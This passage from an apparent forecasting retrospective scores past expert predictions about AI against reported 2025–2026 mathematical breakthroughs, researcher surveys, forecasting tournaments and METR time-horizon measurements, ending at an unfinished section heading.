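In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had thought this was unlikely to happen so soon. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. People had written the problems and already knew the answers, but the models wrote the proofs themselves in ordinary language.

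Unsolved problems were a harder test, and progress on research questions at first looked gradual. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians posted small results from their own work and encrypted the proofs so that no model could have read the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven out of ten right on a second batch in June.

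An OpenAI model had already produced a more important result on May 20, when it disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026) reports that mathematicians with early access checked the argument, which relies on a deep theorem from number theory. In July a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* notes that others have independently verified the cycle double cover proof.

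In August, a doubter could still say that AI was good at a special kind of problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes so far.

**Navier–Stokes.** On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six open Millennium problems, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reported. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Under the official statement, a solution can be either a proof that a fluid with no external force on it always flows smoothly, or an example of a breakdown, with or without a smooth external force. OpenAI's solution uses such a force, so it does not settle what happens without one.

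Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that the agents needed 88 hours, and stresses that they drew heavily on earlier human research. OpenAI's staff also chose the problem and set the agents to work. Leading mathematicians clashed over the announcement. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a prize, so a formal ruling will not come soon.

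On October 6 OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the figures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

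People contributed the questions and most of the tools. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks in two solutions to very different problems. Both replaced a geometric space with an object from another field, and he called them "deeply creative". OpenAI said that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026), so people did little to guide the model once it had started.

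The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, the task is to decide whether some choice of answers satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The best methods known before October took about 1.3ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could bring the base of that power arbitrarily close to 1. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

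On October 26 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which gave human readers a second way to check the result. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that one of its models had found the core of another refutation on October 16 with no human input. People had formulated the hypothesis, though, and had spent decades improving methods for 3-SAT.

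**The Riemann hypothesis.** A simple formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below n, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, or n^(1/2). For example, the estimate for primes below a trillion is off by about 38,000, while the square root of a trillion is a million. One of the October results had already limited the error to roughly n^(7/8). The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought even this weaker result was "complete science fiction".

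On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day the organizations responsible for Lean had passed it and other people had run it through several checkers. They also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and exploits no loophole.

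It is less clear how much of the proof is Alpöge's own. His phrase suggests a collaboration, while Aaronson wrote that Alpöge had "gotten Anthropic models" to prove the result. A reader of Aaronson's post also raised the possibility that a human mathematician had proved it months earlier in about a fiftieth of the length. If so, Claude was not the first to prove it, but that would not change what Claude was able to do.

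Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of what computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP, according to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026). P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open.

### How many problems, and what kind

A few famous successes could give a false picture of the whole field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any single year. Some of the 32 solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance. The ranking favors famous problems, but it makes it hard to cherry-pick the ones AI solved.

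In the same analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with about a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. These figures count against a common way of playing down the results, which is to say that AI mainly finds counterexamples. If that were its main strength, counterexamples should make up a larger share of its results than of human ones. The suspicion was natural in the summer of 2026, because the Erdős and Jacobian results were both counterexamples. A program can try huge numbers of candidates in search of a single object that breaks a general rule, while a proof has to cover every case.

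Neither count measures how often AI fails. The October figure of one in eleven is more useful for that, and it shows that the model could not solve most of the problems OpenAI gave it.

### Scoring the forecasts

Litt's prediction about the Millennium problems failed in less than a year. The Navier–Stokes result refutes it if "autonomously" means that no person supplied ideas while the agents worked. The agents' reliance on earlier human research does not change this, since every proof builds on earlier work. The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker counterexample because Alpöge took part.

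His 15% for the Riemann hypothesis was a probability, so one outcome cannot refute it. Its Brier score is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, and the surprise is 2.7 bits. The speed was more surprising than the result, because a 15% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1.6% a year, which carries about 6 bits of surprise. Litt also appears to have lost his bet more than three years early. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000 and rate at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal.

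| Claim | Type | Confidence | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2023: no amount of data will make language models truly understand multiplication | Method-bound | High | None | Not scorable |
| Tao, 2024: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years | Dated | Moderate | About 2027 | Refuted |
| Litt, about 2025: AI will solve no Millennium problem autonomously in ten years | Dated | High | About 2035 | Refuted |
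| Litt, about 2025: 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ten years | Probability | 15% | About 2035 | Happened in about a year |
| Litt, 2025: 25% chance of AI papers at the level of the *Annals* | Probability | 25% | Early 2030 | Apparently happened in 2026 |
| Sutherland, 2026: solving big open problems will not be AI's greatest impact this year | Dated | Moderate | End of 2026 | Refuted |
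| Leiden Declaration, 2026: "Don't believe the hype" | Advice | – | – | No forecast to score |

Litt described the models of 2025 carefully but wrongly expected their weaknesses to last. He had said that good mathematical research from models would not surprise him once they could do software projects that take a person six months, but they produced the research first.

Part of Litt's view still holds. He considers theorems mainly a measure of how well people understand a subject, and nobody understands 17 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas in them. Whether AI can build a new theory that people find worth learning is a separate question, and a program cannot check the answer.

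### Does success carry over to other fields?

Gary Marcus raised a different doubt the day after the October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might only be a clever use of Lean and computer-generated training data, "with no generality whatsoever". Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model or how the model worked with Lean.

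The argument depends on how companies train these models. A model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. In mathematics the marking is cheap, automatic and reliable, so a company can repeat this millions of times. No program can mark a legal strategy or a hospital plan in the same way. The *Leiden Declaration* made a related point, that companies are assuming skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general.

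Board games support Marcus here. Wins and losses are as easy to check as a Lean proof, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo were each good at only one game. But Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes and programs, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reported that OpenAI got its first batch of ten results, in August, from an early version of its next major model. The models also didn't always need Lean to produce a correct proof. The Olympiad solutions were in ordinary language, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean certificate. That weakens the idea that the models succeeded mainly because of Lean, but the evidence still comes from mathematics.

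A company could test Marcus's claim about generality directly by giving one copy of a model extra training on automatically checked mathematics and leaving another copy alone. Experts would then grade both copies blind on work that no program can mark, such as designing an experiment or advising a client. Marcus would be right if the extra training made no difference to this work, and wrong if the mathematically trained copy did clearly better. Only the companies can easily run this test on their best models.

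Outsiders can compare successive models instead. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written a month before the October release, Marcus (2026) expected recent models to do best where answers are checkable and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. "Loads" is too vague to score, but the gap in performance between the two kinds of task can be measured. If his argument is right, the gap should widen as training on checkable problems grows. If models improve about as quickly on work that only people can judge, either their skill on checkable problems is carrying over or companies have found another way to train them for such work.

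## Surveys of AI researchers checked against events

Most AI researchers never make a forecast that anyone thinks worth recording, so the quotations above are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. A survey is better evidence because its organizers choose the respondents and questions before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can later drop the forecasts that came true or add a striking failure.

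### The 2016 survey

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and four colleagues invited 1,634 researchers to take a survey. All had published in 2015 at NeurIPS (then NIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, responded. The invitation did not reveal the survey's subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it.

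The survey included 32 narrow tasks, and between 24 and 52 people considered each one. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Many of the descriptions were precise. The history essay, for example, had to earn high grades in a high-school class and get past plagiarism detectors. The Go task was harder than AlphaGo's recent achievement, because the program had to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had trained on perhaps a hundred million.

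Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as ten years. To combine the answers, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average reached 50%. Counting from 2016, the combined forecast was 3 years for beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, 5.6 for folding laundry as well as a shop employee, and 9.6 for the history essay. It was 17.6 years for Go, 33 for a New York Times bestseller, and 33.8 for matching the best students in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest. The longest forecast, 43.4 years, was for routinely proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten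 years.

### Scoring the narrow tasks

Levermore (2023) made a first check of the forecasts as of early 2023, using only the answers from people who had named years. He counted the forecasts due within five and a half years of the survey, which left laboratories a year to build each system. The rough probabilities for all 32 tasks added up to about nine expected successes, and he judged that ten had happened.

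He then calculated a Brier score for the median forecasts and recalculated it as if the researchers had given later or earlier dates. The last row of the table is a simple benchmark.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| The researchers' actual answers | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times as soon | 0.24 |
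| Every task comes 1.5 times as soon | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

Moving the AI researchers' forecast dates earlier made the score worse, and so did moving them later, so these forecasts show no general bias in either direction. If the researchers had been habitually dismissive, earlier dates would have improved the score.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The shuffled forecasts did much worse, which suggests that the researchers' ordering contained some information, but Levermore tried only one random shuffle. His method also put the researchers at somewhat of a disadvantage. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he entered 10% for five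 and a half years, although they would probably have given a higher figure.

### The judgment calls

Deciding whether a task has been done is partly subjective, and Levermore thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7, which would make the researchers slightly too optimistic, to 15, which would make them clearly too pessimistic. After readers objected, he changed two verdicts. He stopped counting the video game StarCraft, where DeepMind's program had reached a very high level but had not reliably beaten the best players, and began counting the ability to explain a game move, because ChatGPT could do it. Those two changes alone moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

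The researchers were 90% sure that a program would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and none had, probably because no major laboratory had seriously tried. The question was about what laboratories could do, but scorers can only check what they have done, so a forecast about a neglected task can look overoptimistic even if it was correct.

The date of the check also affected the result. ChatGPT had been released less than three months earlier, and several of the ten successes depended on it. Anyone scoring the same answers in October 2022 would have concluded that the researchers had expected too much.

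### Alexander's comparison with 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. Scott Alexander compared the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He found that six tasks had come sooner than the 2016 median forecast and six later, which was much the same as Levermore's conclusion. He counted nine tasks that came sooner than the 2022 median forecast and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of success that early.

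The count of nine to none is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by June 2023 no task could have been late, and any task already done had to count as early. The 2016 count has a milder form of the same problem, since a task forecast for 2026 could be counted only if it was done early.

Alexander's better evidence is that researchers gave future dates for things that machines had already done. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They also predicted 2025 for two tasks that machines had done in 2021. Alexander considered that respondents may have assumed a survey would not ask about tasks already done. To test this, he looked at five tasks that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT accomplished a few months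 after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

Some of the judgments on these tasks are disputable. One task was to write a short sorting program, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models are trained on many sorting programs, and people who helped judge the tasks disagreed about whether that broke the rules. The poker result does not depend on such details.

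Alexander suspected that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a moderately hard problem, regardless of the current date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their earlier dates. The 2016 answers fit his suspicion, since the median among people who named years was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. If he is right, the good score of 2016 was partly luck, because a habit of answering "five to ten years" happened to suit the period that followed.

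### The 2023 survey and the results since

The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger. The organizers wrote to authors from six publication venues, offered $50 each, and got 2,778 responses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that in the year since ChatGPT, forecasts for 21 of the 32 original tasks had moved earlier and 11 had moved later, with an average shift of one year. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved much further, to about 2030, according to AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys. But the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that researchers now expected 15 of them later. The team ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

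The next table gives median forecasts from the first two surveys, counting only respondents who named years. The forecasts and the outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander, and the later outcomes update his list.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Simple programs in the language Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribing varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
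| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | About 2024 |
| Matching the best Putnam students | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Theorems for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Proofs in 2026 |
| Folding laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
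| Go after a human number of games | 2024 | 2032 | Not known to be done |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best student had scored 90. OpenAI's October 2026 results complete only part of the survey's theorem task, which required the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

The 2023 survey added a task in which a machine is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must solve one without further human input. The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 came about 24 years earlier. The same respondents' programming forecasts were closer. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a working payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model unaided, and coding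 agents were doing both by 2026.

The balanced result of 2023 therefore combined errors in opposite directions. Levermore had already noticed that writing and programming were advancing faster than the researchers had predicted, and games and robotics more slowly. The forecasts for mathematics have since turned out to be much further off than those for either group. Even so, the 2016 respondents' median answer gave theorem-proving a 10% chance by 2026, so they had not ruled it out. If we count the task as done, that amounts to about 3.3 bits of surprise. They were further off on the Putnam, which they gave a 10% chance only by 2031.

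### All tasks or all jobs

The organizers also asked when machines would be better than people at everything, and they worded the question in two ways. Some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Because occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys, Grace and colleagues found that participants gave a later date for occupations than for tasks.

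| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All jobs, 10% chance | All jobs, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The organizers do not know why the gap between the jobs and tasks answers is so large. People who got the jobs question had first given automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

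A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities at fixed dates implied 34 years. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of 30 years among those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and number of citations made little difference.

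Someone could therefore quote 2138 to portray AI researchers as dismissive, or 2047 to portray them as expecting rapid change. Answers that depend this much on wording probably don't reflect settled beliefs. Forecasts for narrow tasks are better evidence because the tasks are well defined, though wording affected those answers too. For Go, the combined forecast in 2016 was 17.6 years, while the median among people who named years was 8.5.

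### The middle of the field

Despite these faults, the surveys show that AI researchers rarely said "never". The most distant of the 32 combined forecasts in 2016 was 43 years. Asking for a year may have encouraged this by implying that the event would happen, but respondents could refuse to give one. In 2023 some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the organizers recorded as 100 million years. Respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates could have answered 0%.

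The sample could also have made the field look more open-minded than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. But only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything, so most cannot have been enthusiasts for the subject.

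The famous dismissals could still be the sincere views of a minority of researchers in the same field. If one in twenty of the 352 respondents in 2016 had been sure that some task was impossible for AI, that would be about 18 people, more than enough to fill a list of quotations. A median doesn't show their views, or those of researchers who expected AI to do everything within a decade.

The surveys cannot test an important group of dismissals, those aimed at a particular method, because their questions covered what AI would do by any method. A researcher could have expected AI to write good history essays by 2023 and still agreed with LeCun that a model trained only on text would never understand a table. The typical researcher in 2016 correctly expected that machines would write such essays by some method, and was very nearly right about the year.

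## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The researchers who answered those surveys had no reward for being right. Organizers of forecasting tournaments announce beforehand how they will settle and score each question, and many pay or rank participants for accuracy. Organizers also recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, so the results show whether AI experts predict AI better than these forecasters do.

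### The MATH and MMLU contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Forecasters competed for prizes through Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. They predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each benchmark by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to postgraduate level.

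| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to mislead) | 70% | 67% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73% | 75% |

The crowd had considered the actual MATH and MMLU scores very unlikely. Its forecasts for the two vision benchmarks were much closer, and one was slightly too high.

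The miss on MATH counted in the 2022 results only because Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50%, on the day of the deadline, June 30. The best published scores before that were below 10%, so if Google had waited a week, the worst forecast of the contest would have looked a little optimistic. The crowd would still have been badly wrong about the pace of progress, and everyone would have seen it within days, but the error would not have counted in the contest until the next deadline, in June 2023.

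Hypermind's software may also have made the crowd look more certain than it was, because it limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, one participant guessed there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have fallen inside their 90% range, but was 90% sure that the limit did not explain the miss on MATH.

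Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He based this on conversations with experts rather than recorded predictions, and said he had underestimated progress too. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year.

By June 30, 2023, the best scores had reached about 70% on MATH and 86% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt could compare several groups, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, came closest, with Steinhardt just behind. Next were the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, then the superforecasters in that tournament, and last Hypermind's forecasters.

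The experts' good showing contradicted Steinhardt's impression from the year before. He thought this was partly because experts who bother to register a forecast may be better at it, and partly because they put in more effort. The opinions he had found poor came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts wrote down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. If he is right, experts can forecast better than their famous dismissals suggest, because most of those were remarks to a reporter or lines in an essay.

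### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued about them with people from their own group and later in mixed teams. They could change their answers as they went.

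By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
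| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result is the easiest to interpret because it either happened or did not. AI systems achieved gold in July 2025, while the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters had given gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the experts had given it 8.6%, almost four times as much. The surprise, log₂(1/p), was therefore 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts, and their respective Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84.

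Because a benchmark score can take many values, each percentage is best read as the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If forecasters are well calibrated, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The superforecasters' three figures were all about 20% or less. If the benchmarks were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would get three figures this low less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%). For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the same calculation gives 8%. But the same few advances in language models raised all three scores, so the benchmarks were not independent, and bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these calculations suggest.

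### The rest of the tournament

The two groups had nearly identical accuracy over all 38 questions, although the experts looked much better on the AI questions alone. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also did not beat two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

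Expecting little to change is a sensible habit for someone who must answer questions on many subjects, but it led to poor forecasts about AI. Some of the superforecasters' error may come from applying to AI a habit that had worked on other subjects.

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic about new technologies, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

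So the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but their optimism proved justified only for AI. The AI experts may have understood where their field was going. Or they may have favored their own field, as the climate experts did, and been luckier. The AI results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the climate results are a good reason not to adjust every technology forecast upward.

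Many of the remaining questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Having one named person decide makes the question possible to score without an agreed definition of the term, but it also means that participants were partly forecasting Bostrom's judgment.

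### LEAP and the Millennium problems

The institute's newer project, a panel called LEAP, collects forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations for their answers.

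Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of those differences were statistically significant. At least in deliberate forecasts, economists and computer scientists seem to have similar views of AI's future.

In the second survey, the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter above 81% and another quarter below 30%. About ten months after the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

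That does not settle the question, because LEAP's rules require more than a correct proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* sets them out. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists in the field must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

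All three forecasts are therefore still open. Because OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026, the Clay Institute cannot recognize it before September 2028. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and an expert who said 10% will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though the event happened, in the ordinary sense, more than a year before the deadline. The solution could still count toward the 2030 question.

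Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 and the Clay Institute would have had to approve it at once. Approval took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem that people had already solved. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but a different company was the first to solve one.

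A panelist who had accounted for the two-year rule would have answered close to zero for 2027, as Mayland did. The median of 10% suggests that many panelists were instead estimating when AI would find a solution. If the forecast is scored on that basis, their surprise is 3.3 bits. Under the official question, 10% was slightly too high. The forecast is weak evidence about the panel's judgment either way, because panelists seem to have answered two different questions.

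### What a single surprise can prove

When an event happens that experts had given a 10% chance, that alone does not show that they were badly calibrated. Suppose the panel is either calibrated, so that events it rates at 10% happen 10% of the time, or underestimates AI, so that they happen 40% of the time. One such event happening multiplies the odds that the panel underestimates AI by four (0.4/0.1). But if the panel also gave 10% to three other events that did not happen, each of those multiplies the odds by two-thirds (0.6/0.9). The combined factor is 4 × (2/3)³, or about 1.2, so the four forecasts together barely favor the view that the panel underestimates AI. Someone who hears only about the event that happened will not make this correction.

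Several misses in the same direction are better evidence than a single miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but LEAP has already produced two more cases.

In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult coding problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

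However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI systems as a group could do. The forecast was too low, since the score counts under the rules, but the percentages overstate the gain in ability.

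The second case concerns how long a task AI can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "80% time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes in 80% of attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, LEAP's panelists predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

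On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel had expected by December had already happened. In November, METR put the 50% horizon, an easier standard, at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. It also estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

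The forecast of 3.4 hours will very probably prove too low. The panel's longer-term forecast looks worse. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from three hours to eight in about five months.

METR's figures from different dates are hard to join into one curve because its test has changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared METR's results for seven models on two versions of the test. Each doubling of a model's horizon on the older version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the newer one. A model whose horizon was four times another's on the old test would therefore have one about 5.3 times as long on the new test, with no change in either model. A forecaster who misjudges METR's next figure may thus be wrong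 about AI or only about the test. Costa also warns against treating results from a single program as independent confirmations, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results he collected came from METR's.

### Forecasts that did well

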